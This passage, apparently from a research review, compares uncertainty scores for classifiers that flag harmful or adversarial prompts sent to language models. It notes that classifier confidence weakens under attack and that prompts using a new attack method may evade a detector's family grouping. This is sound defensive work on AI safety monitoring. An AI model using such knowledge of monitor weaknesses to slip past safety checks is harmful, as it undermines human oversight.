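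Softmax uncertainty is the easiest score to use on prompts, but *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that prompt classifiers' probabilities become less reliable under attack. The Sangfor system and Qian and colleagues' alarm show that distance and credibility are usable too. For HCC, an operator would have to choose whether to group prompts by the harm they seek or by the method of attack. A prompt that seeks a familiar harm by a new method would fall into an existing family under the first grouping but a new one under the second. Nobody seems to have tested either grouping with the pseudo loss, or compared all four scores on the same stream of prompts.
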